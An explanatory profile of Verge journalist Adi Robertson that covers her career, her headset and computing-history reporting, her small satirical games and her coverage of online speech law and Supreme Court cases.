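# Adi Robertson: career as a technology and policy journalist at The Verge

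## Robertson's posts and working methods at The Verge since 2011

Adi Robertson is a technology journalist who has written for The Verge, an American technology news site, since 2011. She worked there as a reporter and senior reporter before becoming its senior tech and policy editor, most likely in early 2023. Her subjects include virtual reality headsets, video games, online speech, copyright and court cases involving AI companies.

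The Verge grew out of Engadget, a gadget blog owned by AOL. Joshua Topolsky, Engadget's editor, left in March 2011 and teamed up with two former AOL executives, Marty Moe and Jim Bankoff, who by then ran the sports network SB Nation. A few days before the launch on 1 November, Roberts (2011) reported in *With The Verge, SB Nation looks beyond just gadgets* that 12 of Topolsky's old Engadget colleagues would be working for the new site. The founders wanted to build an online media company around it, which became Vox Media. Gadget scoops were still central to the site, and Topolsky admitted that it would run a leaked Motorola slide if it got one.

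In September 2022 The Verge redesigned its home page as a news feed, where short signed items called quick posts run among the full articles. In December 2024 it began requiring a subscription, at $7 a month or $50 a year, for some of its reports, reviews and newsletters. In June 2026 Penske Media, already Vox Media's largest shareholder, agreed to buy The Verge and several other brands from Vox. A Penske unit called PMX Global now operates the site.

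### First bylines and the promotion

The Verge's masthead lists a founding editorial team of thirteen that does not include Robertson, so she joined at or around the launch in another role. There is no reliable account of any journalism she did before then.

Robertson's earliest traceable bylines, from January 2012, are about copyright law. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) was a US bill that would have let the Justice Department remove foreign sites "dedicated" to copyright infringement from search results and from the domain name system, which turns web addresses into locations. The Verge's *The Stop Online Piracy Act: the SOPA story so far* (2011) collected the site's coverage, including two items by Robertson. In one, which is almost entirely Chris Dodd's account, she reported that Dodd, chairman of the film industry's lobby group, regretted how supporters had promoted the bill.

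The other item includes more of Robertson's own commentary. Vice magazine had accused SOPA's author, Representative Lamar Smith, of using a photograph on a campaign website without the credit its licence required. The Verge tried to confirm this and found that the site had begun blocking archive services since Vice's article. Robertson allowed that the missing credit "may well have been an honest mistake", then pointed out that SOPA could punish a foreign site disproportionately for the same omission. The criticism was in her own words, but within days editor Nilay Patel published a statement of The Verge's official opposition to the bill, so her early scepticism about SOPA is weak evidence of a personal position.

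By July she had also contributed to the staff series *Verge Favorites*, recommending a bug-ridden vampire role-playing game, a satirical horror film and a Hermann Hesse novel, among other things. She wrote about both copyright policy and games within the site's first nine months.

Robertson became senior editor for tech and policy probably between December 2022 and April 2023. Talking Biz News, a site that follows jobs in business journalism, reported the promotion in *Robertson named senior editor for tech and policy at The Verge* and reproduced the tweet in which she announced it "After 11 years writing for The Verge". The report is undated, but the site lists its Verge news in order of publication. The report appears after Roush (2022), *Policy editor Brandom departs The Verge*, which reported on 2 December 2022 that Russell Brandom was leaving after four years as policy editor. It also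 follows an advertisement for a senior editor for tech and policy and the news that Penske had invested $100 million in Vox Media. The next item is Ahmed (2023), *The Verge promotes Peters to news editor*, from 18 April 2023.

Talking Biz News therefore reported the promotion between those two dates, probably in the first months of 2023, since several other stories came between those on Brandom's departure and her promotion. The "11 years" is consistent with this timing, because the site had turned eleven in November 2022. Her new title also matches the advertised one, so she presumably filled the vacancy as an internal candidate.

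Some web pages still called her a senior reporter in 2024, most likely because event organisers seldom update speakers' profiles. Silicon Flatirons' *Adi Robertson*, an undated profile from a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado, lists her as "Senior Reporter" and may predate her promotion. The Verge's website attaches writers' current titles to their old work, so those titles don't show what job she had when she wrote a piece. The July 2012 list of favourites now carries a note describing her as an editor, as do posts from November 2022, when Brandom had not yet left. The date of her earlier promotion from reporter to senior reporter is unknown.

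Robertson's author page at The Verge listed her as "Senior Editor, Tech & Policy" in June 2026, which is the latest firm evidence of her title. The Penske deal came that same month, so her title could have changed under the new owner, but nothing suggests that it did.

### What the biographies list

Robertson's short biographies have changed over the years, though this may not reflect a change of beat. A speaker page from AWE (Augmented World Expo), a trade conference for virtual and augmented reality, has an older version of the biography now on her author page. The table compares these two versions with the staff biography that Talking Biz News quoted and the profile from Silicon Flatirons.

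| Biography | Title given | Work and subjects listed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff biography in Talking Biz News, at the promotion | None in the quoted part | The startup Magic Leap; histories of Morgantown's transit system and of One Laptop Per Child; the text game *Wake Word* |
| Silicon Flatirons, undated | Senior Reporter | Tech policy, law, speech and moderation, games, virtual and augmented reality; three web games of her own |
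| AWE, 2024 | None | DIY biohacking, survival horror games, virtual and augmented reality, online free expression, the history of computing; "very short video games" |
| The Verge, June 2026 | Senior Editor, Tech & Policy | DIY biohacking, virtual and augmented reality, copyright law, online free expression, the history of computing |

The 2026 version of her bio replaces the AWE version's mention of survival horror games with copyright law and drops the sentence about making very short video games. The rest is unchanged, including the closing joke that readers have probably seen her in a VR headset. An even shorter bio, now attached to the 2012 favourites list, puts online platforms and free expression first and mentions virtual reality and computing history as things she "has covered".

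Robertson wrote about copyright early in her time at The Verge and kept covering headsets after she became an editor, so this was not a change of beat. She was writing about SOPA in January 2012. In 2023 she posted live from Meta's Connect event, where the company presented its Quest 3 headset. At Augmented World Expo the following year, she photographed Palmer Luckey, founder of the headset maker Oculus, with a case that turned out to hold a 2013 development kit, and The Verge ran the picture with her post.

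It is less clear whether her games coverage declined. In spring 2023, around the time of the promotion, The Verge ran two of her posts close together, one on a Texas attempt to make internet providers block abortion-related speech and one on a one-week delay to the survival horror game *Amnesia*. Her posts from the previous November were similarly mixed, with one on a European regulator's criticism of Elon Musk's Twitter verification scheme near another on an invented Martin Scorsese film that Tumblr users were pretending to remember. These posts show that her interest in games continued after she moved into policy editing, but not that she wrote about horror games as often as before, and the deletion may well reflect a real decline.

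The biographies also vary with their audience. Silicon Flatirons focuses on law and policy, and its profile puts policy, law and speech ahead of games. AWE is a headset conference, so the joke about the headset suits its audience. On balance, the biographies show a shift in emphasis towards law and speech, within a range of subjects that was there from the start.

### The policy desk

The larger change in 2023 was in the kind of work Robertson did. In most newsrooms, a section editor decides which stories to pursue, assigns them to reporters, edits the drafts and agrees with more senior editors on what runs and when. Hardly any of this work carries a byline, so a count of Robertson's signed articles would understate her part in The Verge's coverage after the promotion. The articles her reporters sign are also not evidence of her own views.

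In December 2025 the masthead listed four people under Policy: Robertson first, then senior policy reporter Lauren Feiner, senior AI reporter Hayden Field and reporter Gaby Del Valle. Editor-in-chief Nilay Patel and executive editor Jacob Kastrenakes were listed above the sections. The Tech section had its own senior tech editor, Marina Galperina, so Robertson probably does not oversee gadget news, despite the "tech" in her title.

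Most of the policy team arrived after Robertson took over. Politics reporter Makena Kelly left for Wired, according to the news list published with Talking Biz News' *The Verge's Patel on keeping its audience happy*. The same list includes a job advertisement in which The Verge said the policy team's purpose was to explain how lawmakers, courts and regulators affect the technologies people live with, and how technology changes politics and law. It cited the coming US election, Supreme Court cases on online speech and new European rules. Roush (2024) reported in *The Verge hires Feiner as senior policy reporter* that Feiner came from the broadcaster CNBC in January 2024.

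The policy desk took on artificial intelligence more gradually. In April 2024 The Verge announced that it had hired Kylie Robison as senior AI reporter and said she would work closely with both the policy and tech teams. Field later joined from CNBC in the same role, with a brief that included the response of regulators. By the end of 2025 The Verge listed the senior AI reporter under Policy, though two AI fellows remained under Tech. Some of Robertson's own work on AI, such as her court coverage, may therefore reflect her section's responsibilities as much as a growing personal interest in the subject.

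### Forms of work and what they reveal

Robertson writes in several forms, some of which are better evidence of her opinions than others. Reviews are the most direct evidence because they give her own verdict on a product she has used. That verdict should still come from the review itself. In November 2022, her colleague Richard Lawler used the line "Horizon Workrooms is bad" to sum up both her review of Meta's Quest Pro headset and that week's episode of The Vergecast, the site's main podcast. The line fairly indicates her view of Meta's virtual office software, but it appeared in Lawler's post.

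Features, such as Robertson's histories of the One Laptop Per Child project and the Morgantown transit system, reveal a writer's interests through the choice of subject and how the story is told. They can also make an argument, though most of the voices in a reported feature belong to other people. News reports reveal less about the writer's views. In spring 2023, Robertson covered ChatGPT's return to Italy after a ban, but the article's subject alone doesn't show whether she thought the ban was wise.

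Robertson's quick posts are the hardest to attribute, because many consist of a headline, a sentence or two from her and a passage quoted from someone else's article. Her opinion is often in the headline. Responding to reports that Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had dazzled investors by playing *League of Legends* during a meeting, she asked whether he was a genius at the game and answered "(No.)". In the post on Texas, the argument that platforms take speech down because they fear lawsuits comes from someone named Pinsof, whom Wired had interviewed. Robertson evidently thought the point worth passing on, but attributing it to her would go too far.

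Robertson's quick posts sometimes contain original reporting. When New York's transit authority said in April 2023 that it was leaving Twitter, The Verge asked BART, its San Francisco Bay Area counterpart, whether it would follow. Robertson reported in a post of a few lines that BART was staying for now.

Live coverage is a series of such posts written during an event, so it records first impressions. At the Supreme Court argument over the US ban on TikTok, the company's lawyer asked what would follow if China kidnapped Jeff Bezos's children to force propaganda into The Washington Post. Robertson called this the case's "prime metaphor" up to that point and noted that Justice Sonia Sotomayor seemed sceptical. Robertson's judgement of the analogy's importance and reading of Sotomayor's reaction were both open to revision an hour later.

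Her posts from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also need to be read in context. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified for Musk about risks from AI, she observed in The Verge that 20 of the 30 minutes allotted for direct testimony had gone on "basically a generic overview of AI risks". She was questioning whether the testimony had much to do with OpenAI, a doubt that opposing counsel also raised in objections. Out of context, the remark could read as impatience with the idea of AI risk, but it doesn't show how seriously she takes the risks themselves.

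Robertson and Field also shared a byline on a collection of evidence from the trial, so readers cannot tell which of them wrote a given sentence. On The Vergecast, where Robertson appears as a guest, listeners can hear who is speaking. But conversation is looser than edited prose, so a remark she makes there is better evidence of her view when she has also put it in writing.

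## Reporting on virtual reality, games and the history of computing

A virtual reality (VR) headset replaces the wearer's view of the room with a computer-generated scene. Augmented reality (AR) adds digital images to a view of the real world, as when a phone shows a virtual sofa in a real living room. In mixed reality, the digital objects also respond to their surroundings, so a virtual ball might bounce off a real sofa. Companies use "augmented reality" and "mixed reality" loosely, and Robertson often treats them as the same thing.

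When Robertson reviews a headset, she gives as much weight to whether it has software worth using as to what the hardware can do. She also considers the intended buyer, since a fault that hardly matters to a hobbyist can make a headset unsuitable for offices.

### The Quest Pro

Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced the $1,500 Quest Pro headset in October 2022. Ortutay (2022), in *Meta positions new $1,500 VR headset as a laptop alternative*, also cited an expert who thought that doing business in the metaverse, the shared virtual world Meta hoped to build, was still "quite a stretch". Much of the pitch depended on Horizon Workrooms, Meta's virtual office app. Meta (2022) offered people working alone in Workrooms a personal office with up to three huge virtual monitors, and said more updates would follow in the coming months.

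In her review the next month, Robertson wrote that the Quest Pro "isn't very good" and that Meta had seemingly launched it "without plan or purpose", in a passage that the blog 512 Pixels quoted. She called some of its software "irredeemably bad".

Pixel Envy's *Using the Quest Pro Just Feels Like Work* recounts that Robertson found the Quest Pro too painful for her head and eyes to use for long stretches, because of its weight and fuzzy displays. She also complained that some of its features had few uses. The headset supports foveated rendering, which saves computing power by drawing only the part of the scene the wearer is looking at in full detail. Meta had confirmed one app that used it, the game *Red Matter 2*, and Robertson thought the picture was still grainy there. Face tracking lets a wearer's avatar copy their expressions, but it was mainly useful in Meta's own Horizon apps.

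Robertson called Workrooms, Meta's meeting app, "one of the worst apps I've ever used". It was so unreliable that she compared using it to spinning a roulette wheel designed by Franz Kafka. This was probably the most damaging complaint, because Meta wanted to sell the headset to people replacing their laptops, who couldn't ignore a bad meeting app as gamers could.

Other reviewers mostly shared her doubts about the price. Road to VR's *Quest Pro Review* judged the headset better than the older Quest 2 for games in most ways, but not by enough to justify $1,500, and said its value for work depended on other companies making the right apps. Android Central's *Meta Quest Pro review* was much more positive about the hardware. It called the headset "supremely comfortable" and the display "gorgeous", almost the reverse of Robertson's experience, but still struggled to recommend it to any consumer.

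Workrooms had defenders too. In UploadVR's *Hands-On*, the writer missed the three crisp virtual screens as soon as the headset came off. But that was after a brief demonstration, which probably wouldn't have exposed the problems Robertson had with reliability and long sessions. TechRadar's *I spent a week working in VR using my Meta Quest Pro* is a better comparison. Its writer thought Workrooms was "far from the worst" app on the platform and pointed out that Meta labelled it a beta, or unfinished, version. But the same writer felt the headset's 722 grams after a few hours and would have been more comfortable and productive at a real desk. Robertson was unusually harsh about the app, but the TechRadar writer also found the headset poorly suited to a full working day.

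In Platformer's *Meta's metaverse turns Pro*, the writer enjoyed seeing a Meta employee's avatar smile and wink during the launch demonstration. But the writer had reservations about using the headset for office work, and wouldn't have ranked it among the top five ways to read a website.

Meta doesn't appear to have responded publicly to Robertson's review. According to Stuff's *Meta Quest Pro review*, Meta cut the Quest Pro's price by about a third from 5 March 2023, only four months after release. The cut is consistent with the general complaint about value, but no evidence links it to her review in particular.

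### Magic Leap before and after launch

Robertson wrote about Magic Leap, an augmented reality startup in Florida, before it had a product, when it released its first headset, and again when it replaced that headset.

At first, Robertson had little of Magic Leap's to review except its marketing. In *Go ahead, try to guess what Magic Leap does*, published in October 2017, she invited readers to watch a company video and guess what Magic Leap was. She accused the company of taking its "vague grandiosity" to new levels. That December, Magic Leap let a Pitchfork reporter try a music experience it had designed with the band Sigur Rós. In *Magic Leap invited Pitchfork to its studio, and the results are maddening*, Robertson (2017) wrote that the resulting essay gave an interesting look at the company's ambitions. She hadn't yet tried the headset herself, so neither piece is evidence of what she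 thought of the technology.

Robertson tried the Magic Leap One in July 2018, during an afternoon of demonstrations at Magic Leap's headquarters. Her article appeared on 8 August, the day the $2,295 headset went on sale. She liked the hardware more than the earlier pieces might suggest, finding it surprisingly comfortable and possibly the best mixed reality headset she had seen. Its field of view, the area in which it could show images, measured 50 degrees diagonally and was about 45 percent larger than that of Microsoft's HoloLens. But parts of a virtual dinosaur still vanished when she walked towards it, and people who stepped in front of it didn't block it from view because the headset didn't account for how far away they were.

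Road to VR's *Magic Leap One Hands-on Suggests a Headset That’s a Lot Like HoloLens* quoted her conclusion that the headset "didn't feel categorically different" from the HoloLens, by then two years old. The software puzzled her more. Magic Leap had raised over $2.3 billion and employed roughly 1,500 people, yet most of the apps were modest variations on things she had already seen. The main attraction was a shooting game that, according to *Rolling Stone*, had a team of 55 and had been in development for five years. Robertson found it simpler than demonstrations Magic Leap and Microsoft had shown more than three years earlier. She also finally tried the Sigur Rós piece, which she thought was beautiful but clearly artificial.

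Next Reality's *This Is What Tech Reviewers Think of the Magic Leap One* compared coverage from seven outlets and called The Verge's the harshest. That seems to overstate the difference a little. Tom's Guide's *Magic Leap One Previews Are In* quotes Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* advising against buying one, "maybe not for years", and CNET's Scott Stein describing it as more a familiar stepping-stone than a revolution. Several reviewers complained about the field of view. Robertson focused more on the gap between the company's resources and its apps, but her overall verdict was close to the consensus.

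Magic Leap failed with consumers. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's founder, Rony Abovitz, left in 2020 and that its valuation fell from $6.7 billion to $2 billion. Robertson had warned that Magic Leap, unlike its larger rivals, had no other product to fall back on while it waited for the public to accept headsets like its own, though she hadn't predicted that it would fail.

Her tone changed with the second model, which she tried in early 2022. The field of view had grown to 70 degrees, still well short of the 110 or so usual in VR, and the weight had fallen from 316 grams to 248. In *The Magic Leap 2 isn’t a revolution, but it’s a visible improvement*, she wrote of a virtual mountain range on a table that "I can actually see all of it at once". Her remaining complaints included the long wire to a separate computer and the dark lenses that hid the wearer's eyes. She had used the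 headset for only about 30 minutes, with unfinished software.

By this point Magic Leap was selling to hospitals, manufacturers and the defence industry, and around 35 business customers were testing the headset. Robertson said she would never buy one, but she didn't count that against it, because the company was no longer trying to sell to her. The Magic Leap 2 would cost even more than the Quest Pro, yet she criticised it less harshly, probably because it fixed a fault she had complained about in 2018 and was meant for a narrower purpose. Her standards seem to have stayed much the same, at least up to the Quest Pro review later that year.

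### The laptop with the crank

Robertson's best-known piece of computing history also concerns a machine that fell short of its publicity. In April 2018 The Verge published her feature on One Laptop Per Child (OLPC), a nonprofit that set out to give cheap computers to children in poor countries. Elezea's *One Laptop Per Child* (2018) recommended the feature as an excellent history.

The story begins in late 2005, at a UN technology summit in Tunis. Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, unveiled a small green laptop that would cost $100, when rivals cost $1,000 or more. A child would be able to power it with a hand crank. Negroponte talked of distributing hundreds of millions of the laptops. When reporters asked to see the crank work, the one on UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan's laptop fell off, and the one on Negroponte's hit the table after half a turn.

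OLPC's designers dropped the crank almost immediately. Winding it strained the laptop's body and took energy that children in very poor areas couldn't spare. Every laptop the project shipped had an ordinary power adapter instead.

The team also failed to reach the $100 price. It got as low as $130, but only with so many compromises that the laptop barely worked, and the price then rose to around $180. The Benton Institute's *OLPC's $100 Laptop was going to Change the World* highlighted this part of Robertson's account, along with some buyers' reluctance to take a computer without Microsoft Windows. Intel soon offered these buyers a small, rugged laptop that ran Windows. Then the Taiwanese company Asus released the $399 Eee PC, which sold 5 million units in its first year. OLPC had estimated sales of 5 to 15 million and sold about 600,000 by the end of 2007.

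Robertson attributed the failure to more than cost. In her telling, OLPC encouraged governments to judge the laptop on its price and toughness, then disappointed them on both. It also misunderstood what they wanted. Walter Bender, a co-founder, told her that every head of state asked to build the laptop in their own country, while OLPC was concentrating on making it cheaply in Shanghai. Peru ordered nearly a million, but many went to schools with unreliable electricity, and teachers got little training. A controlled study there in 2012 found no improvement in maths or language, but gains in some other cognitive skills. Robertson ended by criticising OLPC for telling the world that every child should get a laptop when it had "never stopped to prove that they needed one".

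She gave the project's defenders a good deal of space. Negroponte didn't respond to her interview requests, but she quoted his earlier estimate that OLPC had put about 50 million laptops in children's hands by forcing other companies to cut their prices. He had an obvious interest in making that very large claim, and it's hard to separate OLPC's influence from the success of the Eee PC. The results from individual countries are firmer. Uruguay gave laptops to its entire primary school population, which Robertson called "a real win", and Rwanda had distributed 275,000. In Nepal, the head of an education nonprofit told her he had found nothing comparable for remote schools without internet access. These examples show that governments and charities could put the machines to use, but not how much the children learned.

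After the feature came out, Bastien (2018), a former contractor, added a different kind of defence in *One Laptop Per Child's $100 Laptop Was Going To Change The World*, a mailing-list reply to someone who saw OLPC as a clear case of "solutionism", the habit of treating social problems as technical ones. Bastien had worked on the Haitian programme in 2008, helping the local team write classroom activities, plan workshops for teachers and translate the software into Haitian Creole.

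That doesn't fit easily with Parenting for Digital Future's *Inside the digital society* (2021), a post on a London School of Economics blog, which argued that OLPC considered teachers unnecessary and gave them no support. Perhaps both are right, and OLPC's founding idea gave teachers little role but the people running it locally had to involve them.

Robertson admitted that she had fallen for the early publicity and vaguely believed in the crank. Before the feature ran, she bought one of the laptops on eBay and found it slow, with a fragile-feeling hinge and keys too small for her fingers, but she had "still never seen anything like it". Elezea's verdict was "a great solution to the wrong problem", but Robertson thought the project's legacy was more complicated than a cautionary tale.

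### Her own games and other people's websites

Robertson has also designed small browser games. She made two of them with Twine, a tool for building interactive stories in which the player usually reads a passage and clicks a choice to reach the next one.

Robertson's game *Wake Word* is named after the phrase that makes a voice assistant start listening. The player is about to start a new job at Cadabra, the only company left after the Disruption War. Cadabra sells books, clothing, defence technology and mortuary services. Before starting work, the player has to get out of an apartment where a personal AI assistant controls everything from the temperature of the shower to the player's social credit score. The game has twelve ways to fail and only one way to succeed.

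The game is satire, not Robertson's forecast of where AI is heading. Its target is easy to recognise because Cadabra was Amazon's original name. The satire extends to the rules, as the player can win only by getting to work on time for Cadabra, which runs everything, and becoming "a productive citizen" of its domed civilisation.

By December 2020, Robertson had released *Cyberpunkland*, which reverses the usual goal of a city-building game. The player is the hospitality manager of an evil corporation called Xoxl and has to keep Blade City dirty, dangerous and violent. Residents come for a "hip, gritty vacation" from a dull life under late capitalism. The game satirizes cyberpunk, the science fiction genre of hackers and sinister corporations, and how easily a company could sell the genre's bleakness as a style.

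Her journalism also reflects her interest in odd corners of the internet. In autumn 2022 she tried several times to reach the creator of FanFiction.net, an archive of fan-written stories that users feared was about to close, and reported in a post for The Verge that she got no answer. In 2023 she wrote *Something Awful is racing to save the best and worst of web history*, a Verge article about a long-running humour site. Her AWE biography also mentions DIY biohacking, in which amateurs experiment on their own bodies, but does not indicate her opinion of it.

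Some of the games Robertson has covered are about running social networks, which she also writes about. In *Moderator Mayhem*, the player swipes to decide which posts a social network should take down, including reviews of the film *Cocaine Bear*. Robertson announced that she would "win content moderation", which she described as "both normal to want and possible to achieve". The following year she tried *One Billion Users*, a card game in which players build rival social networks. In *This card game lets you build the ideal social network*, Robertson (2024) began by boasting that her own network was booming and had attracted the coveted Trendsetter.

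## Reporting on online speech and the regulation of platforms

Robertson's policy reporting relies on three legal ideas that people often mix up. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, but it doesn't generally limit private companies. It may also protect a platform's content moderation (its decisions to remove, limit, label or rank users' posts), because choosing what to publish can be a form of speech. Section 230, a law that Congress passed in 1996 and could repeal, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post and for removing posts in good faith.

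### Donald Trump's suit against Twitter

In *Judge dismisses Donald Trump's Twitter ban lawsuit* (2022), Robertson covered a case brought by Trump and several other banned users. Twitter had suspended Trump's account on 8 January 2021, shortly after the attack on the US Capitol, citing "the risk of further incitement of violence". James Donato, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case on 6 May 2022.

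To win his First Amendment claim, Trump had to show that Twitter had acted on behalf of the government. The complaint quoted Democratic politicians who had called for a ban, but Donato replied that legislators "are perfectly free to express opinions" without speaking for the state. According to *Federal Judge Dismisses Trump Lawsuit Against Twitter* (Hendrix, 2022), Donato also thought the plaintiffs' own account suggested that Twitter had responded to each user's circumstances rather than to a government rule.

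Trump also wanted the court to declare Section 230 unconstitutional. That claim failed because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the law had anything to do with their bans. Twitter didn't need Section 230 to justify the bans, since its terms of service let it suspend an account "at any time for any or no reason". Donato also didn't have to decide whether Twitter had a First Amendment right to moderate.

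Robertson expected any amended complaint to struggle, but thought Elon Musk might well restore Trump's account after buying Twitter. Musk later restored it. Trump's appeal was still pending when the company, by then called X, settled in February 2025. CNN (2025) reported that Meta had agreed the month before to pay roughly $25 million to settle a similar suit. Trump's return to the presidency may have influenced those settlements more than the strength of the claims did.

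### Three Supreme Court hearings

Trump had also unsuccessfully invoked a Florida law against social media "censorship". That law and a similar one from Texas reached the Supreme Court in February 2024. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, argued that both violated platforms' First Amendment rights.

Robertson was openly skeptical of the laws. When the court set the date, she wrote that the cases concerned whether the two states "can take over social network moderation", and wondered if Justice Clarence Thomas would get "the crackdown he so craves". On the morning of the hearing, she called the laws "explicitly pro-Republican", but linked to articles on the laws' appeal across party lines and warned that the ruling could affect other attempts to regulate technology companies.

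During the hearing she posted every few exchanges, usually with a justice's question or remark as the headline. Several posts were about how many services the Florida law covered. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the law "so, so broad" and raised the example of Etsy, an online marketplace far smaller than Facebook. Florida's lawyer suggested that Etsy's moderation had little to do with speech. Robertson responded with the headline "Etsy isn't political? Ohh, boy." and pointed to the company's difficulties over posts about Israel and Palestine.

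She also corrected Justice Neil Gorsuch, who had suggested that Section 230 depends on treating platforms as common carriers, businesses like telephone companies that must serve everyone. Robertson called this "a weird take" and explained that courts regularly apply the law to small blogs, and that Congress passed it partly so that services wouldn't be punished for moderating posts to stay family-friendly. This was more useful than quoting Gorsuch without comment, because a reader who knew little about Section 230 could easily have taken his premise as settled.

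Robertson thought the hardest question was how far the court should protect large technology companies from regulation in general. Justice Elena Kagan had suggested that a law could target companies for their size alone without violating the First Amendment. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether private messages and Gmail might count as common carriers even if social media feeds didn't.

In July 2024 the court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. Kagan's majority opinion still treated selecting and ordering posts in feeds like Facebook's as protected expression, and rejected Texas's aim of correcting the balance of views there. Robertson had identified both issues, though the justices had pressed them hard enough that other attentive listeners would have too.

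The TikTok case, which the court heard on 10 January 2025, concerned a law requiring the app's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell it or see it banned in the United States. On The Vergecast in May 2023, Robertson, Nilay Patel and David Pierce had discussed Montana becoming the first state to ban TikTok, according to Anghami's description of the episode, *Supreme Court Saves Social Media, Montana Bans TikTok*. A federal judge blocked Montana's ban before it took effect.

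At the 2025 hearing, Robertson covered Kagan's exchanges with Elizabeth Prelogar, who defended the law for the government. Kagan asked how the ban fit with Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. Prelogar replied that Congress was concerned with who controlled TikTok, not what people saw there. Kagan also doubted that secret manipulation set TikTok apart, since other social networks' algorithms are just as opaque.

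Robertson noted Prelogar's fallback argument that protecting Americans' data was reason enough for the law. The court unanimously upheld the law a week later, largely on that ground. Robertson had also pointed out that the temporary delay TikTok wanted would leave enforcement to Trump, who had promised to save the app. The court didn't grant the delay, but Trump repeatedly put off enforcement after taking office.

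Five days after the TikTok hearing, the Supreme Court heard Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, the adult industry's challenge to a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Robertson wrote in a preview that the case could reset a 21-year-old precedent that had effectively barred strict age checks online. In that earlier case, the court had blocked a federal law partly because filtering software might protect children while burdening adults less.

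In June 2025 the court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three, using a more lenient test than in the earlier case. It didn't formally overrule that case, but the result was close to the reset Robertson had described. Her headline, "Online porn is on the chopping block today", was less accurate, because adults could still visit the sites if they proved their age.

### Margrethe Vestager and the power of gatekeepers

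Another approach, based on Kagan's point about size, is for governments to limit a platform's market power without regulating its choices about speech. Robertson discussed this approach with Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, in an interview at the SXSW conference in Austin. The Verge released the interview as a podcast on 17 March 2022, according to Podknife's *How the EU is fighting tech giants with Margrethe Vestager* (2022), and Muffett (2022) reposted the transcript under the same title.

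The EU was then finishing its Digital Markets Act. Vestager explained that in an ordinary competition case, officials first had to prove that a company dominated a market, which could take "a surprisingly long time". The new law would instead let them name the largest platforms as "gatekeepers" in advance, using objective criteria. A gatekeeper couldn't favour its own services over competitors' and would have to give businesses on its marketplace the data their sales generated.

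Robertson asked about the cynical view that companies would simply pay the fines. Vestager conceded that this was already happening in the Netherlands, where Apple was paying the competition authority about €5 million a week instead of changing its App Store. She said that under the new law, fines would increase and the EU could eventually break up a repeat offender.

The interview then turned to speech and the Digital Services Act, a companion law that would require platforms to take down illegal material when someone flagged it. Robertson asked whether platforms would remove too much to be safe, perhaps at the expense of vulnerable groups. Vestager answered that users would receive notice and could ask to have their posts restored.

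Robertson's best question was about a conflict between the two aims. Many people wanted fewer powerful gatekeepers, yet after Russia invaded Ukraine they relied on those same companies to cut off Russian propaganda. Vestager replied that the action against the state broadcasters Russia Today and Sputnik was part of EU sanctions, and that sanctions would also work with many smaller platforms. Her answer is convincing for sanctioned broadcasters, but not for ordinary disinformation, which is often legal. To deal with that, Vestager relied partly on a code of conduct signed by the big platforms, which might be harder to run with hundreds of small ones.

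### The threat from lawmakers

Robertson gave her own opinion more directly in *How America turned against the First Amendment* (Robertson, 2022), an essay published that November, days before the midterm elections. She wrote that the internet let people speak to one another "at a scale unprecedented in human history", which had made the shortcomings and difficult cases of free speech law more obvious. She accepted that these problems were real, but objected that politicians of both parties, and some judges, had responded by attacking long-accepted principles, often incoherently. In a passage that the First Amendment Coalition quoted, she accused them of abandoning their responsibilities "in favor of wielding raw power".

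Supporters of regulation can answer that the First Amendment often protects companies better than it protects their users. Balkin (2023), a law professor, predicted that digital companies would use the amendment to escape regulation, including rules meant to protect users' speech and privacy. A writer for the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that the precedents were much less settled than they seemed, and that politics would therefore decide how courts applied them to social media.

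Balkin's objection is hard to dismiss, because a person whom a platform bans unfairly gains nothing from the platform's right to moderate. But one can accept this and still oppose laws like Florida's. In The Verge's *Can we regulate social media without breaking the First Amendment?*, a guest whose organisation had filed a brief in the Florida case thought the law was unconstitutional but also criticised the companies' First Amendment arguments as too broad.

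Robertson doesn't oppose every rule for platforms. In the winter before the NetChoice hearing, she praised a New York bill as "actually interesting". The bill would have made large social networks let outside services block or mute posts on a user's behalf, giving users more control without the state choosing what they saw.

### The Take It Down Act

By 2025 Robertson worried more about who would enforce speech laws than about how lawmakers wrote them. The Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces. Robertson opposed the bill in March 2025 in *The Take It Down Act isn't a law, it's a weapon*.

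Robertson agreed that the images were a serious problem and that in normal times the bill could be a step towards solving it. The usual debate, she wrote, was about a tradeoff in which platforms would probably remove some lawful posts by mistake but victims would gain protection. That tradeoff only makes sense if the government enforces the law against everyone, and she argued that the Trump administration used laws to punish its enemies and excused its friends.

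Her main example was X, where fake explicit images of Taylor Swift had spread in 2024 and Musk had cut much of the moderation staff. Musk was also running a government cost-cutting operation that seemed able to cut the FTC's funding, and Robertson asked "in what world does the FTC step in" if X ignored the law. But she wrote that the administration could use the law against Wikipedia, which Musk often attacked, if trolls filled the site with fake nudes, and could also threaten Apple over encrypted messages. She concluded that the rules for platforms "could be worse than useless", however well Congress drafted them.

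Robertson thought prosecutors could still use the bill's criminal provisions to help some victims. She suggested that people who wanted platforms to do more should turn to state lawmakers, protests and investigative reporting.

The best reply came from Indicator, a publication about online deception, which quoted her warning about Wikipedia. It described an experiment led by Qiwei Li at the University of Michigan, in which researchers reported AI-generated nudes to X. X removed all the images reported as copyright violations and none of those reported as nonconsensual nudity, so a legal duty to remove images can work even on X.

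The comparison is imperfect, though, because copyright owners can sue a platform themselves, whereas victims under the Take It Down Act depend on the FTC. Indicator's writer agreed that the FTC was unlikely to act against X. X might still comply in case a later administration enforced the law.

Indicator's writer also doubted that Trump needed the bill to pressure platforms, since Meta had already changed its moderation policies to suit him. Robertson had partly anticipated this objection, writing that courts could still throw out a baseless case, but that a new law would give the administration a better pretext and make the fight longer and more expensive. Indicator's writer ended up fearing that the government would abuse the law, but also that the law might be the best chance of fighting deepfake nudes.

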